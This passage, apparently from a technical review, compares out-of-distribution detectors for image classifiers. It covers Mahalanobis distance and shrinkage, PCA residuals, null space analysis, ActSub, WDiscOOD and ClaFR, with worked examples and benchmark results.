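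They also found that class information in the features mostly repeats what MSP already measures. Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all training images improved the residual score by 5.6 points when they used the score alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with MSP. This helps explain why the residual can add information that a classifier's confidence lacks. But most of the test images belong to known classes, so the results are weak evidence of how well the residual detects new classes.

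The residual's usefulness also depended on the network. The residual alone gave an AUROC of only 55% to 57% for two convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, compared with about 75% for transformer features on ImageNet.

### The difficulty of estimating small variances

Dividing by small variances makes the distance sensitive to errors in estimating them. If the true variance along a component is 0.01 but the estimate is 0.001, that component gets ten times the weight it should.

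Such errors are common when there are few images for each feature. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, random matrix theory predicts that the eigenvalues estimated from n images with K features will range from about (1 − √(K/n))² to (1 + √(K/n))². With 512 features and 50,000 images, this range is 0.81 to 1.21. With 1,000 images, it is 0.08 to 2.94, so the smallest component would be weighted about 12 times too heavily. With fewer images than features, some estimated eigenvalues are zero and the covariance matrix has no inverse.

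Rippel and colleagues addressed this with shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance matrix with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction. Each eigenvalue λ_i becomes

(1 − ρ)λ_i + ρλ̄,

where λ̄ is the average eigenvalue and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the amount of shrinkage. In the idealised CIFAR-10 example, ρ = 0.1 raises the small eigenvalues from 0.03 to 0.037 and lowers the large ones from 4.03 to 3.64. The trailing components then count about 19% less.

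Shrinkage did not solve the problem completely. Rippel and colleagues set a threshold that should have wrongly flagged 0.3% of flawless products if the features were Gaussian. With EfficientNet-B0, a smaller version of the network, the actual rate was 13.5% for all components, 18.9% for the trailing ones and 5.8% for the leading ones. The covariance matrices behind these rates were computed from many randomly altered copies of the training images. Without those copies, the detector flagged nearly every flawless product.

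The trailing components can therefore rank images well but still be a poor basis for calculating a threshold. Setting the threshold on held-out ID images avoids relying on the Gaussian formula. Held-out images also show whether the variances estimated from the training images are too small, a problem that a larger training set won't necessarily correct.

Shin and Kim found that the residuals were close to Gaussian for ViT-B/16, but that extreme values were much more common for convolutional networks. A covariance matrix doesn't describe such extremes, so they used distances to nearest neighbours instead.

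Normalising the length of the features seems to make the Mahalanobis distance more reliable. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) tested this with many ImageNet networks, and the normalised distance was the best detector in 30 of 44 cases. Its average FPR95 was 7 points lower than that of ViM, the best earlier method. MaRS, however, worked better without the network's final normalisation step. Di Salvo and colleagues think that step removes useful differences in variance.

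### Reconciling these results with the CIFAR figure

The results may conflict because the figure used near OOD data, whereas Kamoi and Kobayashi used far OOD data. Ren and colleagues found that, for a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, AUROC fell as they removed leading components from the Mahalanobis distance. The marginal distance, which had worked well on SVHN, reached an AUROC of only 52.88%.

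For near-OOD data, the relative Mahalanobis distance makes the trailing components count less. It subtracts the squared marginal distance from the squared class-conditional distance. A component that doesn't separate the classes adds nearly the same amount to both, so the two amounts nearly cancel. This raised AUROC from 74.98% to 81.08%.

Results on ImageNet also fit this explanation. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026), a detector that uses only the residual had an AUROC of 55% to 78% on near OOD data, 88% to 94% on far OOD data, and 95% to 99.8% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. The difference between near and far is partly circular, because OpenOOD sorted its ImageNet test sets into those groups by how well existing detectors performed on them.

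The distinction between near and far OOD data doesn't explain every result. In tests by Peng and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 89.9% for a CIFAR-100 classifier with SVHN as OOD data, but only 43.4% with MNIST. Handwritten digits are far OOD data, yet they tended to have smaller distances than the CIFAR-100 test images. One possible reason is that simple, mostly black images activate few features and so produce little variation along the trailing components.

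The choice of ID data also matters. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, Ren and colleagues obtained 83.81% from the marginal distance, compared with 52.88% for the reverse pair. *NECO* reports a similar difference for the length of the residual. Trailing components can therefore help detect near OOD data when the classifier has only ten classes.

Scaling can't explain what the figure shows, because dividing all the coordinates on one component by the same number stretches or shrinks both densities equally and leaves their overlap, AUROC and KS distance unchanged. Scaling matters only when a detector combines several components. It helps explain why the Mahalanobis distance often beats the unweighted reconstruction error, and why Peng and colleagues got better results by scaling the scores for the leading and residual subspaces separately. For their CIFAR-10 classifier, with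 the leading subspace limited to nine components, this cut FPR95 from 31.3% to 17.2% on SVHN, but only from 31.0% to 30.0% on iSUN, a set of scene photographs.

The remaining explanation is that small differences on many components add up. Suppose the variance on each of the 503 trailing components is 10% larger for OOD images than for ID images. On a single component, the KS distance is about 0.01 and the absolute value of the coordinate has an AUROC of 51.5%, so the two densities look identical. If the components are independent and Gaussian, summing all 503 squared coordinates, each divided by its ID variance, gives an AUROC of 86%. Correlations between the components would reduce this gain.

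The marginal result for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the same pair of datasets as in the figure, suggests that something like this happens in practice. The marginal distance makes little use of the gaps between classes, but its AUROC was still 83.81%. Much of that signal probably comes from components beyond the first ten. The comparison is indirect because Ren and colleagues used a different network from Granz and colleagues.

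The evidence therefore suggests that trailing components tend to be more useful for far OOD data, and that even for near OOD data they can contain a signal too weak to see on any one component. The figure by Granz and colleagues is compatible with both explanations because it stops at the twentieth component.

None of these studies includes the experiment that would separate the explanations most clearly. It would use one CIFAR-10 classifier and the same ID test images, with CIFAR-100 and SVHN as OOD data. For each OOD set, it would report the AUROC of every component, of the first nine together and of components 10 to 512 together, with and without scaling. The partial distances should use the overall mean, so that the first nine components match the class subspace. The nine-component score should also include the distance to the nearest class mean, to detect images that fall between classes.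 Repeating the experiment over several training runs would show which differences are larger than the variation between runs.

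## Choosing the subspace by the classifier's weights instead of by variance

PCA ranks directions by how much in-distribution images vary along them. The final-layer weights W can also rank directions, by how much a step along each one changes the class scores. The two rankings agree in a fully collapsed network, where the leading components and the rows of W span the same subspace. In a real network, a direction with large variance can have almost no influence on the decision, and one with small variance can have a large influence.

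### Movements that leave the prediction unchanged

Suppose a network has three features and two classes, with weight vectors w_1 = (2, 1, 0) and w_2 = (−2, 1, 0). The table shows what happens when the feature vector z = (1, 3, 2) moves along each axis:

| Movement | New z | Logits | Probability of class 1 | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 3, 2) | 5 and 1 | 98.2% | 5.02 |
| −1 along the first axis | (0, 3, 2) | 3 and 3 | 50% | 3.69 |
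| +2 along the second axis | (1, 5, 2) | 7 and 3 | 98.2% | 7.02 |
| +10 along the third axis | (1, 3, 12) | 5 and 1 | 98.2% | 5.02 |

Only movement along the first axis changes the class probabilities. Movement along the second raises both logits equally, so it changes the energy but not the probabilities. Movement along the third, however far, does not change the logits. This third axis is the null space of W, the set of all vectors n with Wn = 0.

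PCA doesn't use the classifier's weights. If familiar images had variances of 1, 25 and 9 along the three axes, the first principal component would be the second axis, which has no effect on the class probabilities, and the last would be the first axis, which determines the class.

The null space has K − rank(W) dimensions, where rank(W) is the number of linearly independent rows in W. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has K = 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the null space has at least 1,048 dimensions.

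### Null space analysis

Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, used the null space to detect outliers. Their score is the share of a vector's length that lies outside it:

NuSA(z) = ‖Pz‖ / ‖z‖, where P = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W

projects onto the weight span. In the example, the score is 0.85 for (1, 3, 2) but only 0.25 for (1, 3, 12), although the two vectors have identical logits. A low score marks an input as an outlier. NECO uses the same ratio with a subspace from PCA.

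The method also adds this ratio, summed over the fully connected layers, to the training loss. The printed sign is puzzling because minimising the loss would lower the ratio for training images, but the test procedure flags inputs with a low ratio as outliers. The implementation may have used the opposite sign.

Cook and colleagues took 64 features per image from a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10. They trained a small network on these features for some of the ten classes and used the other classes as outliers. The added loss term hardly affected classification accuracy. With five known classes, averaged over all 252 ways of choosing them, the method did better than several dedicated outlier detectors but worse than three others, including one based on nearest neighbours.

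However, the wide residual network had trained on all ten classes, so the outliers were new only to the small network. Their features probably formed separate clusters already, unlike those of a class that neither network had trained on.

### ActSub: a decisive and an insignificant part

The null space contains only directions with no influence at all on the logits. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth also include directions with little influence in ActSub, the detector that they present in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They find these directions with the singular value decomposition,

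W = UΣVᵀ.

The columns v_1, v_2, … of V are perpendicular directions in the feature space. A step of length one along v_i changes the logits by a vector of length σ_i, the i-th singular value. In the example, the v_i are the three axes, with singular values of 2.83, 1.41 and 0.

In *FEVER-OOD*, Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024) regard directions with zero or small singular values as a weakness of the energy score, because ID and OOD images that differ only along them get nearly the same energy. They retrain the network with a penalty on small singular values, or insert a linear layer to reduce the number of features. When applied to a method that trains on generated outliers, their approach lowered average FPR95 from 39.98% to about 36% on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

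The extra layer cannot remove the blind spot from the original features, because two successive linear layers are equivalent to one matrix with C rows, which still has a null space of at least K − C dimensions. Any benefit of the layer must come from how retraining changes the features.

ActSub leaves the network unchanged and uses these directions to judge whether an input is OOD. It calls the part of z along the first k singular directions decisive and the rest insignificant. It chooses k so that the average lengths of the two parts on the training images are as close as possible. For the single vector (1, 3, 2), k = 1 gives lengths of 1 and 3.61, and k = 2 gives 3.16 and 2, so k = 2 is the better choice. Choosing k this way requires no OOD data. Zöngür and colleagues found that a larger or smaller k lowered AUROC.

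ActSub then computes two scores:

1. For the insignificant part, it finds the most similar insignificant parts in a random tenth of the training set and averages their cosine similarities. If the average is c, the score is −log(1 − c).
2. For the decisive part, it applies an activation-shaping method, normally SCALE, and computes the negative energy from the resulting logits.

The final score is the insignificant score raised to a power λ, times the decisive score. The exponent λ is tuned on validation data and is 2 for ResNet-50. Suppose two images both have a decisive score of 20, but their average similarities are 0.9 and 0.8. Their insignificant scores are 2.30 and 1.61, so with λ = 2 their final scores are about 106 and 52.

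The insignificant score measures how closely an image's activity outside the chosen subspace resembles that of training images. Unlike a reconstruction error, it doesn't depend on familiar images having little activity there.

### The direction that softmax cannot detect

In the three-feature example, the second axis raises both logits equally. In general, if **1** is a vector of C ones and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, the direction

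p = W⁺**1**

has this property whenever the rows of W are linearly independent, because then Wp = **1**. Moving any distance along p leaves every class probability unchanged.

Zöngür and colleagues compared p with two sets of directions for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Among the singular directions of W, p aligned almost perfectly with the one with the smallest non-zero singular value. This fits the earlier argument that the loss never changes the sum of the weight vectors, while weight decay gradually shrinks it. Once that sum is small, z has to move very far to raise all logits equally.

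As mentioned earlier, p also lined up with many high-variance principal components, most strongly with the first. Much of the direction in which this network's features vary most therefore does nothing to separate the classes. This is a clear exception to the rule that leading components carry class structure, but it comes from one network with a thousand classes and does not show whether the first component of a CIFAR-10 classifier separates its classes.

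### What each part reveals

To find out which part of the features matters, Zöngür and colleagues computed the cosine-similarity score from the decisive part, the whole feature vector and the insignificant part. They used the ResNet-50 and OpenOOD's ImageNet test sets. The last two columns give the AUROC after multiplying each version by the decisive energy score:

| Features compared | Near | Far | Near, combined | Far, combined |
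|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive part | 70.18% | 76.34% | 81.89% | 92.47% |
| Whole vector | 71.75% | 87.77% | 84.11% | 96.00% |
| Insignificant part | 67.51% | 92.74% | 84.24% | 96.96% |

The insignificant part did 16.4 points better than the decisive part on far OOD data, but it did worst on near OOD data, where the whole vector did best. Trailing components also tend to be more useful for far OOD data.

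The decisive part does contain information about far-OOD images, despite its low result with cosine similarity. With SCALE and the energy score instead, it reached 93.58%, slightly more than the insignificant part. When the energy score is included, using the whole vector instead of the insignificant part lowers the result by only 0.13 points on near-OOD data and 0.96 on far-OOD data. Most of ActSub's performance therefore comes from combining two kinds of score, not from separating the features for the similarity score.

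The same study compared four ways of dividing the feature space. Ordinary PCA treats the 512 leading components, which explain 95% of the variance, as decisive. Adjusted PCA first sets the variance along p to zero, which moves p into the residual. The null-space version treats the whole weight span as decisive, and the last version uses ActSub's own cut. The AUROCs were:

| Division | Insignificant score, near | Insignificant score, far | Decisive score, near | Decisive score, far |
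|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 64.10% | 71.55% | 80.97% | 96.10% |
| Adjusted PCA | 65.68% | 90.62% | 81.37% | 96.36% |
| Null space | 66.43% | 92.20% | 81.68% | 96.35% |
| Singular directions | 67.51% | 92.74% | 84.90% | 93.58% |

Moving one direction out of the leading subspace raised the far-OOD AUROC of the insignificant score by 19 points. An ordinary PCA residual excludes all high-variance directions, including those that don't affect the decision, whereas the other divisions keep at least some of them. This is a more likely explanation for the gain than a signal in p itself, because the null space is perpendicular to p and does even better.

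The null space's advantage over the PCA residual may depend on the score. *WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) says that the paper that introduced ViM gives evidence that the PCA residual works better than the null space. ViM measures the residual's length, whereas ActSub measures its direction.

The decisive scores also cast doubt on one of ActSub's two motivations. Zöngür and colleagues argue that insignificant directions interfere with activation shaping because they change individual activations without changing the logits. But removing these directions (the null space) before applying SCALE raised AUROC on near data by only 0.3 points over plain SCALE's 81.36%, and slightly lowered it on far data. The larger gain on near data, to 84.90%, came from also removing directions with small but non-zero singular values, which changes the logits.

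Some of that gain may also come from tuning. Zöngür and colleagues chose SCALE's settings using ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, which they counted as ID data.

### Comparison with WeiPer and SCALE

ActSub had the following AUROCs on the OpenOOD benchmark for ImageNet. One version replaces SCALE with GEN, a score based on the class probabilities.

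| Detector | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeiPer+KLD | 80.05% | 95.54% | 75.00% | 90.32% |
| SCALE | 81.36% | 96.53% | 59.03% | 75.22% |
| ActSub with SCALE | 84.24% | 96.96% | 77.12% | 90.64% |
| ActSub with GEN | 77.81% | 95.90% | 78.45% | 91.62% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 76.99% | 86.38% | 80.09% | 92.60% |

With ResNet-50, ActSub's lead is clearest on near OOD data, where its FPR95 was 52.60%, compared with 59.76% for SCALE and 61.39% for WeiPer+KLD. On far OOD data, the AUROC hardly changed, but ActSub's FPR95 was 14.29%, compared with 16.53% for SCALE and 22.08% for WeiPer+KLD. SCALE alone beats WeiPer+KLD, so only part of ActSub's lead over WeiPer+KLD comes from dividing the feature space.

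ActSub also works with few stored examples. When Zöngür and colleagues replaced the random tenth of the training set with cluster centres equal in number to 0.1% of the training images, AUROC fell by only 0.5 points on near data and 0.1 on far data.

On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR images, ActSub improved on SCALE by less than one point, from 96.16% to 96.87% for CIFAR-10 and from 88.44% to 89.35% for CIFAR-100. These averages cover four far-OOD datasets and don't include the pairing of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100.

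### Do the insignificant directions behave like a random network?

Zöngür and colleagues suggest that the insignificant part works well because training does not change it. They argue that the loss is constant along these directions, so the network keeps the behaviour that its random starting weights gave it. Other research has shown that features from random networks can support difficult classification tasks.

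The first step of this argument is correct for the feature vector itself, since the loss pulls z only within the weight span. But training changes the weights of earlier layers, and those changes affect all of z. Suppose, as a simplification, that z = Ah, where h is the output of the earlier layers and A is the last matrix before z. The coordinate along a null direction n is

n · z = (Aᵀn) · h.

The vector Aᵀn may stay close to its random starting value, because it receives no direct gradient from the loss, but h comes from layers that training has changed thoroughly. At best, the insignificant part is a random projection of trained features. W also changes during training, so a direction that ends up in the null space may have influenced the logits earlier.

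An experiment on image corruption supports this objection. Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections*, also divided features by the singular directions of W, and compared clean images with corrupted copies. The shift along low-influence directions partly predicted the shift along high-influence ones, much better than chance. The two parts therefore respond to some of the same changes in the image.

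Weight decay can also suppress information outside the class subspace, as Yang, Kar and colleagues argued, so training may affect even directions that don't change the loss.

The results for MobileNetV2, a smaller network trained on ImageNet, are evidence against a general benefit of random features. The insignificant score had an AUROC of 96.42% on Textures but only 64.83% to 73.12% on iNaturalist, SUN and Places. Its average across the four datasets was 76.20%, below MSP's 78.43%. With ResNet-50, the insignificant score averaged 89.90%. MobileNetV2 has 1,280 features, so its null space may have as few as 280 dimensions, which could explain part of the difference between the two networks.

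Zöngür and colleagues do not test an untrained network. A simple check would be to compute the same similarity score from a ResNet-50 with random weights. The explanation would be plausible if the AUROC on far data came close to 92.74%, but if it were much lower, training must be what makes the insignificant directions useful.

### Choosing directions by how well they separate the classes

WDiscOOD, the detector by Chen and colleagues, uses neither total variance nor the final weights. It uses linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions w with a high ratio of between-class to within-class variance:

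J(w) = wᵀΣ_B w / wᵀΣ_W w.

Suppose one direction has a variance of 9 between classes and 9 within them, and another has a variance of 1 between classes and 0.01 within them. PCA ranks the first direction higher because its total variance is 18, compared with 1.01 for the second. Discriminant analysis ranks the second higher because its ratio of between-class to within-class variance is 100, compared with 1 for the first.

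The detector has three steps:

1. Whiten the features, which means rescaling them so that the within-class variance is the same in every direction.
2. Find the directions with the highest ratios. These form the discriminative subspace, and the directions perpendicular to them form the residual subspace.
3. Add the distance to the nearest class mean in the discriminative subspace to α times the distance to the overall mean in the residual subspace. A large total means unfamiliar.

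WDiscOOD is closely related to the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance, which is the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean after whitening. If the discriminative subspace contains all differences between the class means, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squares of WDiscOOD's two distances. WDiscOOD mainly changes how much each distance counts.

WDiscOOD's results are accordingly similar to those of the Mahalanobis distance. Averaged over six OOD sets for ImageNet, its AUROC was 87.23% with ResNet-50 and 94.44% with ViT-B/16, compared with 86.64% and 94.27% for the Mahalanobis distance. These figures are not comparable with ActSub's, because the energy score's AUROC on this ResNet-50 was 49.84%, about the same as guessing.

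Chen and colleagues also compared their residual distance alone with the PCA residual used in ViM. Theirs had a higher AUROC on both ResNet-50 (86.56% against 84.01%) and ViT-B/16 (93.72% against 92.44%). It is unclear whether the choice of subspace explains this, because their residual also benefits from whitening. Without whitening, the AUROC of the full WDiscOOD score on ResNet-50 fell from 87.23% to 81.17%, a larger gap than that between the two residuals.

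The two subspaces worked best on different OOD datasets. The discriminative distance had the lower FPR95 on SUN, Places and iNaturalist, and the residual distance did better on Textures, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. ActSub's results with ResNet-50 were similar. Its insignificant score reached 98.33% on Textures and 82.08% on Places, while its decisive score reached 89.09% and 95.05%. With both ways of separating class information from the rest, textures were easier to detect outside the class directions and scenes were easier to detect within them.

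### Reconstruction from the weights alone

*Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes its detector, ClaFR, in terms that resemble PCA, but ClaFR's subspace comes from the final layer's weights, W. ClaFR keeps enough of the leading singular directions of W to account for about 90% of the sum of the singular values. It needs no training images, which is useful when privacy rules prevent access to them.

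The score is the length of the projection of z onto the chosen directions, which are the columns of U_M. The paper derives this score from the reconstruction error and treats the two as equivalent. The two scores rank images identically only if all feature vectors have the same length. The published procedure does divide z by its length, which makes the score almost the same as the one in null space analysis.

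On ImageNet with ResNet-50, ClaFR had an average AUROC of 89.32% over five OOD sets, compared with 86.99% for NECO and 86.01% for energy. Its two largest gains over energy were on ImageNet-O, from 70.38% to 78.42%, and Textures, from 88.89% to 95.66%. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, ClaFR reached 93.62% on CIFAR-100 and 98.96% on SVHN, within one percentage point of the best competing detectors.

ClaFR divides by the length of z, which includes the components outside the class directions, so these results may not be due to the class directions alone. A vector with a large null-space part gets a low ClaFR score even when its logits are normal, as in the example with z = (1, 3, 12).

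ClaFR relies on OOD images having a smaller share of their length in the high-influence directions. Yang, Chen and Huang found the opposite tendency on corrupted ImageNet images, where unknown classes had a smaller share than known ones in the low-influence directions, and so a larger share in the rest. They use this only as a weak cue for grouping images, and their data and cut-off differ from ClaFR's. Still, whether OOD images have the larger or smaller share seems to vary. This favours scores like ActSub's, which compare an image with training examples, over scores that rely on one share being high.

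### Singular directions in vision transformers

ViT-B/16 has 768 features, fewer than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the columns of W are linearly independent, the null space contains only the zero vector, so any change in z changes at least one logit. There may not even be a direction that leaves the softmax output exactly unchanged, because 768 features cannot produce every pattern of 1,000 logits. Null space analysis has nothing to measure in such a network, but some singular directions still affect the logits much less than others.

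Yang, Chen and Huang measured how much these differences matter for classification by restoring only the high-influence coordinates of corrupted images to their values from the clean originals. This recovered 97.0% of the lost accuracy for ViT-B/16 and 96.7% for ResNet-50. So the transformer's decisions also depend mostly on a limited set of directions, even though its null space is probably empty.

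ActSub can use the remaining directions, which have little influence on the classifier's decision. On this transformer, ActSub with GEN beat plain GEN by 2.15 points on near-OOD data and 0.27 on far-OOD data. But the relative Mahalanobis distance, which is based on how the features of familiar images vary and doesn't use W, did better on both.
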